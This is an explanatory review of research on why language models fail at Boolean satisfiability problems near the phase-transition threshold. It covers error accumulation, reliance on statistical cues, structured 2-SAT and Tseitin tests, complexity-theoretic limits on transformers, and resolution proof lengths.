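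Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. They also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. The system completed the puzzle without error. If each call is right 999 times in 1,000 and the errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion.

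A model can quickly check a proposed assignment to a satisfiability problem, which can expose an earlier error for it to correct, but the answer "unsatisfiable" has no such quick check. Some errors are also harmless. A search that wrongly rejects one solution may find another, and a bad reason for rejecting a branch doesn't affect the answer if the branch contains no solution.

### Error rates on long tasks

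*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether error rates stay constant, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

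Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

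Each error a model makes raises the chance of further errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, since it begins only after the first error, but it matters when the model could otherwise recover.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write a chain of thought before each answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the test removed their earlier chains of thought from the conversation and left only the answers. In a satisfiability search, a model's earlier mistakes remain in the same chain of thought, so the result may not apply there.

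Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Only the final sum counted, so the models could correct slips along the way. The last column below shows the rate of uncorrected errors implied by each length, assuming a constant rate.

| Model | Steps completed with 80% success | Implied error rate |
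|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

R1 managed more than 100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it had to answer directly. These lengths are approximate because Sinha and colleagues used only 20 to 50 samples for each leading model. The rates are also for simple additions, and checking a clause may be easier or harder.

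When the researchers tested each operation separately, looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers caused almost no errors, but keeping a running total did cause errors. A satisfiability search requires more of this record-keeping because the model has to remember which variables it has set and which values it has withdrawn.

Asking the models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma models in the early turns, but the extra text filled their available space sooner. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

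### A few hard steps

Errors can also be concentrated in a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy for two puzzles and measured the error rate at each step separately. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. The other puzzle was Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most of its steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%, for o4-mini from n = 12 and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15.

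A few such steps can make accuracy drop sharply. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves. If a model always gets 166 of them right but fails on each of the other two 70% of the time, it completes the puzzle 9% of the time. The drop can occur as soon as the puzzle is large enough to contain the hard steps.

Voting does not solve this problem, because the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. With voting, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% at n = 11 to 16% at n = 12 and zero at n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised its success rate to 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. They suggest that looking ahead lets a model detect and revise moves that lead to a contradiction.

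The hard steps were largely different for different models, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Repeated attempts at logic problems suggest that models make both random slips and persistent errors. Extra attempts helped most models on the small 3-SAT formulas of Balachandran and colleagues, as one would expect from random slips. But GPT-4o still failed on many of the larger logic-grid puzzles after 128 attempts.

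### Errors that build up together

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant rate of independent errors fitted their data poorly. They tested R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model and length.

They propose that attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text, is slightly imprecise, and that these small errors add up over a long text. Because the text consists of many similar tokens, such as digits, the errors tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the text's length. Once the total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

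The resulting formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible error directions. When q is 2, the predicted accuracy at length c simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this prediction, for r = 0.0001, with the accuracy under a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length | Errors that build up together | Constant rate of independent errors |
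|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Unlike p^L, this curve starts with a plateau and then drops even when plotted against length itself. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fits most tasks well, and they offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once they made the model follow a fixed method. This suggests that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

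A good fit does not establish that attention is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure the noise inside the models, and a version of the formula in which errors grow more slowly with length fitted about as well. Their tasks also need no search, and each step depends on only a few tokens, whereas setting one variable in a satisfiability problem can affect clauses anywhere in the problem.

### R1's mistakes on a ten-variable formula

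These studies did not measure errors step by step on satisfiability problems. The closest evidence comes from Hazra and colleagues, who annotated R1's chains of thought for two formulas it got wrong. One formula, with 10 variables and 30 clauses, was satisfiable, but R1 judged it unsatisfiable.

R1 began much as a solver would, looking for variables that appear only with or only without negation and counting how often each variable occurs. It set x₇ to true and x₉ and x₁₀ to false, then tried making x₄, x₅ and x₆ all true. This led to a contradiction, so it went back and changed x₆ to false. But it still treated x₃ as true, a value it had assigned in the branch it had just abandoned. It concluded that x₂ had to be false and reached another contradiction.

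This slip did no harm. The clauses (x₃ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₇) and (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₃) require x₂ to be false whenever x₇ is true, whatever the value of x₃, so the branch had no solution anyway.

R1 then went back further, tried x₅ = false and then x₄ = false, and came to the clause (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄). It concluded that x₅ had to be true, overlooking that x₁₀ was false, which already satisfied the clause. This slip ruled out a solution in the branch it was searching, since setting x₇ to true and every other variable to false satisfies all 30 clauses.

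R1 could still have recovered, because the formula has another solution in which x₆, x₇ and x₈ are false and the rest, including x₁₀, are true. R1 considered changing x₁₀ but stopped with part of the search tree unexplored. GPT-4o failed on the same formula in a simpler way. It satisfied the clauses one after another, never backtracked, and answered "unsatisfiable" when it reached a clause that its earlier choices had made false.

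In the second annotated failure, R1 proposed an order for an unsatisfiable restaurant puzzle. The order must have left at least one diner dissatisfied, so a careful final check would have exposed the mistake. Hazra and colleagues also report that R1 sometimes overlooked clauses, for example considering only 47 of 48.

These two selected failures don't give an estimate of p, because Hazra and colleagues do not report how often each kind of mistake occurred. The 30-clause formula has a density of 3, well below the satisfiability threshold, so R1 failed there without facing an especially difficult search.

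The misread and overlooked clauses fit the error-accumulation account well, since longer formulas and longer searches give a model more chances to make these mistakes. The outdated value of x₃ fits less well, because a model can make this kind of mistake only after backtracking. How often it happens should therefore depend on how often the model has to backtrack, and a formula that requires more backtracking could have a higher error rate per step as well as more steps.

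R1 stopping its search doesn't fit the account, because a model that made no mistake in any step would still fail if it stopped before reaching a branch that contained a solution.

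## Explanation: the statistical cues run out

The error-accumulation account assumes that a model searches and makes errors along the way. A rival explanation is that most models barely search, and instead respond to features of an easy formula that correlate with the answer, such as its length. On this view, they fail near the threshold because those correlations disappear there.

### The argument and who makes it

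Hazra and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper by analogy with solvers. A solver's rules of thumb, such as first setting the variable that occurs most often in the shortest clauses, work well at low and high densities but stop helping near the threshold, where the solver has to search at length. They suggest that language models may also exploit regularities in easy formulas, but that most of them have no reliable search to fall back on.

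The argument has three premises:

- Formulas far from the threshold contain cues to the answer.
- Formulas near the threshold contain few such cues or none.
- The models rely on these cues instead of searching.

The premises about formulas can be checked without testing any model. The premise about models could be true of some and false of others, and Hazra and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which ones they mean. In their abstract, they suggest that "all current models struggle when statistical shortcuts are unavailable", but in their discussion, they partly exempt R1, which they think has learned something of the underlying search, although it often stops too early. In their 2024 paper on GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries, they had concluded that language models could not truly reason at all.

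The models that Hazra and colleagues tested had probably read about satisfiability during training, since they readily used terms such as "backtracking". Hazra and colleagues argue that familiarity with similar formulas would help little in the hard region, where shallow patterns are weak.

### What the number of clauses gives away

Clause density is a very good cue at the extremes. None of the formulas that Hazra and colleagues generated with a density below 2.6 were unsatisfiable, so "satisfiable" is always the right answer there. Far above the threshold, "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) describes the same pattern in logic problems written as ordinary sentences. In the simplest of these, the chance that the sentences are consistent is close to 50% only when the number of sentences per noun falls within a narrow range.

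Near the threshold, density stops being informative, but other, weak cues remain. *Improve SAT-solving with Machine Learning* (2017) cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues, whose program learned to predict whether hard formulas were satisfiable and was right 70% of the time. A language model may not be able to pick up the same cues.

Density is also less useful in the search version, because a model that guesses "satisfiable" still has to find a satisfying assignment. Density alone could therefore explain high scores above the threshold but not below it.

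The simplest version of the explanation, that models judge satisfiability by clause density, seems to be wrong for many general-purpose models. A model that did this would answer "unsatisfiable" at a density of 6 and almost always be right. In Verma's test, Llama 4 Maverick got every formula at that density wrong, and other models have shown a similar bias toward "satisfiable".

### The satisfiability ratio

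A more promising version concerns how easily a model can come across a solution. A formula's satisfiability ratio is the share of possible assignments that satisfy it. For example, a three-variable formula with four different clauses rules out four of the eight assignments, so its ratio is 50%.

This ratio is also the chance that a random guess succeeds. For random 3-SAT formulas with m clauses, it averages (7/8)ᵐ, whatever the number of variables. A slightly more careful program does much better by reading the clauses in order, skipping any that already contain a true literal, and making each of the others true by setting one of its unset variables. It never changes a value it has set, so it fails when it reaches a clause whose three literals are all false.

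For random formulas, the program's chance of success can be calculated exactly. With ten variables, there are 120 possible choices of three variables for a clause. If the program has set eight variables, 56 of these choices contain only set variables, and all three literals are false in one case out of eight. The next clause therefore stops the program with probability 56/120 × 1/8, or about 6%. Adding these probabilities over all the clauses gives the last column of the table.

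| Clauses (ten variables) | Random guess | One pass without revising |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 94% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 61% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 28% |
| 43 | 0.32% | 7% |
| 60 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

The program's success rate falls steadily from 94% to 7% as density approaches the threshold. The program never searches and uses no cue to whether the formula is satisfiable, so neither longer searches nor weaker cues can explain the decline. It does well on short formulas only because they have many solutions. If it also answers "unsatisfiable" whenever it gets stuck, it will be right about every unsatisfiable formula. Its score will then recover at high densities, so even this crude method can produce the whole trough.

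GPT-4o used much the same method on the 30-clause formula described earlier, and Hazra and colleagues characterise its approach as a greedy search without backtracking. Such a search works only when solutions are plentiful, so GPT-4o still relied on easy formulas, but it was following a procedure rather than recognising a statistical pattern.

### General-purpose models and R1

To see how much models depend on a formula having many solutions, Hazra and colleagues compared success rates with satisfiability ratios. They used only satisfiable formulas and analyzed the hard and easy regions separately. In all regions, the general-purpose models did better on formulas with higher ratios. The pattern held for both the restaurant puzzles and the lists of integers, and GPT-4 Turbo had shown it in 2024.

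Guessing and greedy choices would both produce this result, but so might the length of the formulas. The average ratio depends only on the number of clauses, so formulas with low ratios tend to be longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In the GPT-4 Turbo test, the highest ratio in the hard region was about 0.4, which is typical of a formula with seven clauses. A formula that short can be in the hard region only if it has about three variables. Comparing high and low ratios therefore partly means comparing tiny formulas with larger ones. A cleaner test would compare formulas with the same number of variables and clauses but different numbers of solutions.

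R1's success rate hardly changed with the satisfiability ratio. This is good evidence that R1 was not relying on luck or a single greedy pass, since both would have failed more often on formulas with few solutions. It also means a shortage of solutions cannot explain why R1 did worse near the threshold. The cue-based explanation fits the general-purpose models much better than it fits R1. Hazra and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion.

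### Structured 2-SAT formulas

Random formulas make it hard to separate cues from search, because length, density and difficulty change together. In February 2026, Es-sebbani and colleagues published a test that avoids some of these problems by using 2-SAT formulas with a known structure. 2-SAT needs no long search, so search length cannot explain a failure. When they presented the work in July, they said that if a model really reasons, its accuracy should stay stable when the formula's presentation changes but its meaning does not.

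They generated four main families of formulas:

- **Implication cycles** are unsatisfiable, because a loop of implications leads from a literal to its negation and back.
- **Equivalences** are satisfiable. Some variables are free, and each of the others must equal a free variable or its negation.
- **Forced values** are satisfiable. Pairs such as (x ∨ a) and (x ∨ ¬a) force x to be true, and the remaining clauses contain either no negations or only negated variables.
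- **Bridges** are satisfiable. One group of clauses has no negations, another has only negated variables, and a single clause connects the two groups.

The researchers tested six open reasoning models, including OLMo-3 32B, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS-120B, and one open general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B. A program turned each clause into a plain sentence about, for example, which rooms are lit. For satisfiable formulas, the researchers recorded whether the model gave the right label and whether it also gave a valid assignment. The table shows both figures where they apply, each based on ten formulas in six wordings.

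| Family | Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo-3 32B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication cycles (label) | 20 | 18% | 88% | 97% | 93% |
| | 100 | 20% | 52% | 77% | 40% |
| Equivalences (label / assignment) | 10 | 100% / 2% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 83% |
| | 50 | 93% / 0% | 83% / 2% | 98% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| Forced values (label / assignment) | 50 | 98% / 72% | 98% / 83% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 98% |
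| | 100 | 100% / 50% | 83% / 15% | 98% / 73% | 100% / 83% |
| Bridges (label / assignment) | 50 | 98% / 13% | 97% / 67% | 100% / 62% | 100% / 83% |
| | 200 | 98% / 0% | 67% / 0% | 93% / 17% | 73% / 23% |

GPT-OSS-120B labelled every 50-clause equivalence formula correctly but gave a valid assignment for only 8% of them. Formula length cannot be the main reason, because the model gave valid assignments for 98% of the 50-clause forced-value formulas. It also did not reach its output limit, since none of its answers in the study were cut off.

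The equivalence formulas also show that a formula with a low satisfiability ratio can be easy to solve. Each variable that is not free adds two clauses and halves the ratio, so a formula with 50 clauses has a ratio of 2⁻²⁵, or one in 34 million. A random guess will almost certainly fail, but anyone can solve the formula by choosing values for the free variables and copying or reversing them to get the rest. The program that never revises a value also always succeeds if the clauses are in the order the generator writes them. The reasoning models therefore failed at a task that requires careful record-keeping across many variables but no search or luck.

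Es-sebbani and colleagues also found that formulas with more free variables were considerably harder for the models, which is surprising because such formulas have more solutions. With the number of clauses fixed, adding free variables multiplies the solutions and the possible assignments equally, so the proportion of assignments that are solutions stays the same.

The bridge formulas give the clearest sign of a shortcut. They were hardest when the two groups were about the same size and easier when one group dominated. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this to the model using a simple majority rule. If most clauses contain no negations, setting nearly every variable to true satisfies most of the formula. The rule works less well on a balanced formula, where the model has to keep the two groups apart and deal with the clause that joins them.

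### Changes that should not matter

Es-sebbani and colleagues also added filler clauses that do not affect the answer. These clauses use new variables, so they can be satisfied independently of the original formula. Adding 30 fillers to 20-clause formulas or 25 to 75-clause formulas made results significantly worse on all three satisfiable families. Fillers made no significant difference on the implication cycles.

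This sensitivity is limited evidence that the models rely on statistical cues, because fillers also add text to read and variables to assign, so a model that reasons properly but makes occasional mistakes would do worse too. On the equivalence formulas, 20 original clauses with 30 fillers were easier than 50 original clauses, which suggests that both the structure and the length of a formula affected the models.

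Shuffling the clauses leaves the length unchanged, but it significantly affected results on all four families. It improved results on the equivalence formulas. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that groups of related clauses had led models to settle on a wrong structure too early. The improvement shows that these models were not simply satisfying one clause after another, because that method always works in the original order and can fail after shuffling.

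Order can also affect a genuine search. A solver that chooses variables in the order they appear may reach a solution quickly in one version and slowly in another. With enough time it would solve both, but a model that sometimes stops early might not. The models were also not sensitive to every change in order. Moving the connecting clause in the bridge formulas made no significant difference, apparently because many models restated the problem as an unordered set of conditions before solving it.

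In another test, the researchers doubled a 50-clause formula by adding a copy that used new variables. A model that noticed the repetition could solve one half and reuse the answer. The models rarely noticed, and the doubled formulas were about as hard as formulas with 100 different clauses. This shows that the models missed a shortcut more than it shows that they rely on cues, since a basic solver would also do the same work twice.

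A test by Verma comes closer to isolating surface form. It uses pigeonhole formulas, which state that every pigeon can have its own hole even though there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Verma took five of these formulas, with 12 to 56 variables, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes don't affect the length of the formula or of its shortest proof by resolution, a standard rule for deriving new clauses.

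Llama 3.3 correctly called all five original formulas unsatisfiable but was right on only 7% of the altered versions. A modern solver needed about 7,100 conflicts to solve the largest original, so Llama 3.3 is very unlikely to have searched it and more likely recognised a textbook example. Recognising the pigeonhole principle is a valid way to solve the problem, but Llama 3.3 could no longer do it without the familiar layout. It also misjudged 19% of satisfiable formulas resembling the pigeonhole problem as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of similar size and density.

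Llama 4 Maverick scored 0% on the originals and 7% on the altered versions. Because it had no correct answers to lose, this small change doesn't show that it is robust. The test supports the cue-based explanation for one of the two models, but both are general-purpose, so it did not cover reasoning models.

### Formulas that are hard to prove unsatisfiable

A different approach is to keep the obvious cues fixed and vary the problem's actual difficulty. *Beyond Clause Count*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tao Jiang and Shaowei Cai, does this with unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas. Each formula describes a network in which every link is a variable, and specifies whether the number of true links meeting at each point must be odd or even.

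Suppose that exactly one of the two links at each corner of a triangle with links a, b and c must be true. Then a differs from b, b differs from c, and c differs from a, which is impossible because each link is either true or false. The same contradiction can occur in larger networks. Every true link touches two points, so the numbers of true links at all the points must add up to an even number. If the parities specified for the points add up to an odd number, the formula is unsatisfiable.

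The contradiction involves the whole network, and no small group of clauses reveals it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model's input contains many small clauses and no indication that they express rules about odd and even numbers.

The shape of the network determines how long a proof by resolution must be. In a ladder-shaped network, a proof can proceed rung by rung from one end, keeping track of only the few links that connect the finished part to the rest. An expander is a network in which every sizeable group of points has many links to the others. In an expander, the clauses derived along the way become very long, and the shortest proof grows exponentially with the size of the network.

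Jiang and Cai found that families of Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses could differ substantially in difficulty for language models, so clause count can't be the full explanation. This doesn't show that the models were trying to build proofs, because the families also differed visibly in number of variables, text length and clause length, according to Verma.

Even a clear effect of proof difficulty would have two possible explanations. A model might fail more often on the expander formulas because it searches properly but can manage only a short proof, or because it relies on a familiar pattern that happens to be more common in ladders.

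Verma repeated the comparison with ladder and expander formulas of similar size and almost equal density. If proof difficulty affected models as it affects solvers, the models should have done better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did (38% correct on ladders and 18% on expanders), and so did Mistral Large 3 (47% and 30%), but Llama 4 Maverick did worse on ladders (22% and 53%). Averaged over the three models, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points.

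The result suggests that these general-purpose models were not searching as a solver does, but the test is less severe than the headline figure of 51 would suggest. The solver met up to 51 times as many conflicts on expander formulas as on ladder formulas, but only at about 60 variables. The models received formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and up to 24 variables the ratio was only three to four. All the formulas of both kinds are also unsatisfiable, so a model that answered "unsatisfiable" more often for one kind would score higher on it without proving anything. Ladders contain a few two-literal clauses that expanders lack, which could be enough to change a model's answers.

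Verma also gave the formulas to GPT-OSS-120B, but it returned no readable verdict on 78% of the whole set, so the comparison does not show whether a reasoning model does worse when the proof is longer.

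## Explanation: the search is longer than the model can write

A reasoning model has to write its search down within its token budget, but on hard formulas the length of a backtracking search grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a model solves formulas by writing out such a search, the search will no longer fit once the formula is large enough, even if the model never makes a mistake.

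The argument fails if the model has a shorter method. It might work out the answer internally and write very little, or it might use an algorithm that needs less search. Results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, limit both possibilities.

### What a model can compute without a chain of thought

A transformer such as R1 or GPT-4o passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input means more work in each layer but doesn't add layers. Without a chain of thought, the model has to reach its answer within this fixed number of layers.

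Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates may compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is true when more than half of its inputs are true. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they answer at once.

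Checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula is in TC⁰. A circuit can look up the value of each literal, test whether each clause has a true literal, and then test whether all the clauses hold. TC⁰ circuits can also count, so they can compare the number of clauses with 4.267 times the number of variables. In principle, a model could therefore check an assignment, or guess from clause density whether a formula is satisfiable, without writing out any reasoning.

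Solving a formula seems to require more. Even a Horn formula, which can be solved without guessing, can force a long sequence of values, each dependent on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that Horn satisfiability is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If it were in TC⁰, TC⁰ would equal P. Hardly anyone expects that, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026, so the limit on transformers depends on an unproven assumption.

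These theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. A large enough network could test all 1,024 assignments of a ten-variable formula in parallel in a few layers, so the theorems don't explain why general-purpose models fail on formulas that small.

### What a chain of thought adds

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on earlier results. A chain of thought with T tokens allows about T successive rounds of computation instead of one.

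Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The transformer computes the gates one by one, using wiring stored in the numbers that mark each token's position. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition needed no chain of thought. The other three tasks, which included computing a circuit's output, probably require many successive steps. Shallow transformers solved these three with a chain of thought, but without one, transformers needed many layers or failed altogether.

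If the number of reasoning steps a transformer writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on what a transformer can compute with a chain of thought. An ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of the transformer's reasoning on an input of length n in time proportional to t² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Unless P equals NP, then, no transformer can solve every 3-SAT formula with a chain of thought whose length grows polynomially with the formula's length, because a computer could simulate that transformer and solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

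This is the precise version of the claim that the model must fail at some size. It covers every method the model might use, but it guarantees only that some formulas are too hard and doesn't give the size at which they appear.

### A transformer built to backtrack

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can carry out the search itself. For any limits on the numbers of variables and clauses, they describe a seven-layer transformer that correctly decides every 3-SAT formula within those limits by backtracking in its chain of thought.

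The transformer represents each clause and the current partial assignment as lists of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers to count how many literals in each clause could still be true. If a clause's count is zero, the search has reached a conflict. If the count is one and the clause isn't yet satisfied, the remaining literal must be true. In the six-clause example from the introduction to backtracking, setting a and b to true leaves c as the only literal in C1 that could be true, so the transformer would write c next.

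It does this for all the clauses at once, so it never has to write out each check. Every token it writes is a guess, a forced value, an instruction to backtrack or the final answer. In the worst case, a formula with p variables takes p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables.

Pan and colleagues built a working model of the design by setting its weights directly instead of training it. The model correctly labelled all 102,000 test formulas, which had 4 to 20 variables and densities between 4.1 and 4.4. Its longest chains of thought stayed within 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens for p variables, which is 139 tokens for 10 variables and 485 for 20, because propagation and early conflicts removed almost all of the worst-case search.

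They then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, to write the same kind of search. Each training set contained 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The models gave the right label for more than 99% of new formulas of the same sizes. Every step was valid in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the kinds of formula used for training and testing. This held even for pairs of formulas that differed by one literal, so the models weren't just judging by density.

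Accuracy dropped drastically on formulas with more variables than in training, but the length of the search can't explain why. A 20-variable formula takes up to 352 tokens in the notation used, and the hand-built model needed at most 485 more to solve it. The total of 837 fits within the trained models' limit of 850.

Pan and colleagues see the failure as support for their theory, in which a larger formula requires a larger transformer. But their proof shows that a transformer of a certain size is sufficient, not that a smaller one must fail. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to search on formulas of some sizes without learning a method that works on other sizes.

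### Why unsatisfiable formulas need long proofs

When a backtracking search ends without finding a satisfying assignment, it has in effect proved that none exists. The proof needs only the resolution rule. From (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), where A and B stand for any other literals, the rule derives (A ∨ B). This is valid because the value of x makes only one of the two clauses true, so A or B must make the other true.

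The 2-SAT formula from the introduction, (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c), is unsatisfiable. If b is true, both values of c fail, and resolving the last two clauses on c gives ¬b. If b is false, both values of a fail, and resolving the first two clauses on a gives b. Resolving b with ¬b leaves a clause with no literals, which no assignment can satisfy. The search branches three times, on b, c and a, and the proof has three steps, one for each variable.

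As Beame, Karp and colleagues explain in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, the same conversion works for any failed backtracking search. The resulting proof is never larger than the search tree, so if every resolution proof for a formula is long, every backtracking search on it is long too, whatever order it sets the variables in. Clause learning doesn't avoid this limit, because solvers also derive learned clauses by resolution.

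Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that these proofs are exponentially long for random formulas. For each fixed density above the threshold, there is a positive constant κ such that, for large n, almost every formula with n variables requires a proof of at least 2^(κn) steps. Unlike the argument from P and NP, this result does not depend on an unproven assumption, and it applies to typical formulas as well as the worst ones.

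A transformer could shorten the text somewhat by examining several branches per token. But the work it can do per token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so the number of tokens would still have to grow exponentially.

Beame and colleagues showed that the constant κ decreases gradually as density rises, so proofs remain exponentially long well beyond the threshold. In *Heuristic average-case analysis of the backtrack resolution of random 3-Satisfiability instances*, Cocco and Monasson measured how quickly the search tree of a simple backtracking program grows. The last column is calculated from their measurements.

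| Density | Size of the search tree grows as | Variables needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (satisfiable) | 2^(0.034n) | 29 |
| 4.3 | 2^(0.089n) | 11 |
| 7 | 2^(0.048n) | 21 |
| 10 | 2^(0.032n) | 31 |
| 20 | 2^(0.015n) | 65 |

In three of their examples, the program needed 7,597 branching points for a formula with 120 variables at density 4.3, 6,335 for 200 variables at density 7, and 6,610 for 300 variables at density 10. So for formulas far beyond the threshold, the search also exceeds any fixed length limit once there are enough variables.

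These lower bounds apply only to resolution. Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues proved a similar bound for cutting planes, a method that reasons with inequalities, in *Random Θ(log n)-CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes*, but only for formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms of October 2026 take slightly less than exponential time, so they must use reasoning that short resolution proofs can't reproduce. But a model that backtracks is still subject to the resolution bounds.

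### Why satisfiable formulas can be much easier

To show that a formula is satisfiable, a model only has to find one assignment that works. It doesn't have to prove that every other assignment fails, and it may not need to backtrack.

WalkSAT, a local search program, starts with a random assignment to all the variables. It picks a clause that the assignment violates and changes the value of one variable in it, which makes the clause true. It usually picks a variable whose change violates few other clauses, but sometimes it picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. It repeats this until every clause holds or it runs out of time.

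On the six-clause formula, WalkSAT might start with a, b, c and d all true, which violates only C3, (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d). Changing c to false repairs C3 but violates C1, (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c). Changing a to false repairs C1 and leaves every clause satisfied, so WalkSAT has found a solution in two changes without keeping a record of what it tried.

Local search is often fast on large random formulas below the threshold. At density 3.5, WalkSAT's running time typically grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, while the search tree of Cocco and Monasson's program doubles in size with every 29 added variables. Below a density of about 3, their program rarely has to backtrack. Local search can't show that a formula is unsatisfiable, because failing to find a solution doesn't prove that there isn't one.

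If search length limits a model, it should fail on unsatisfiable formulas at smaller sizes than on satisfiable ones, particularly if it can switch to local search. A bias towards answering "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" could also produce or hide this difference, so a fair test would require the model to give a valid assignment for satisfiable formulas and a checkable argument for unsatisfiable ones.

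Some models occasionally use local search. Hazra and colleagues describe outputs in which a model listed dishes to order and dishes to avoid, then changed the lists to resolve conflicts. R1 also tried this on a restaurant puzzle that had no solution, so it could not have succeeded.

### What a larger token budget should buy

Suppose the search for a formula with n variables takes A × 2^(n/s) tokens, where A is a constant and s is the number of extra variables that doubles the search length. With a budget of B tokens, the largest formula a model can solve then has s × log₂(B/A) variables. If the explanation is correct, each doubling of the budget should therefore raise this limit by s variables.

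The table gives two rough estimates for formulas near the threshold. The first extends the limit that Pan and colleagues measured, 8p × 2^(0.08p), to larger formulas. The second starts from Cocco and Monasson's 120-variable formula, which led to about 7,600 dead ends. It assumes 400 tokens per dead end, which is how many o1-preview wrote per solver conflict on logic-grid puzzles. The total is then halved for every 11 variables removed.

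| Token budget | Variables, in the compact notation | Variables, at 400 tokens per dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 62 | 35 |
| 32,000 | 72 | 46 |
| 64,000 | 82 | 57 |
| 128,000 | 92 | 69 |
| 1,024,000 | 125 | 102 |

The sizes are uncertain because the compact-notation estimate comes from formulas with at most 20 variables, and the other estimate combines a single formula with a rate from a different kind of problem and solver. But in both columns, a larger budget would help little. Doubling it adds 10 to 12 variables, and going from 32,000 tokens to more than a million adds fewer than 60.

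GPT-5's results on near-identical pairs of formulas are roughly in line with these sizes. It could tell most pairs apart at 25 variables, but at 50 only about a fifth of its runs finished before timing out. Either longer searches or slower responses to longer prompts would explain the timeouts, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with a longer time limit.

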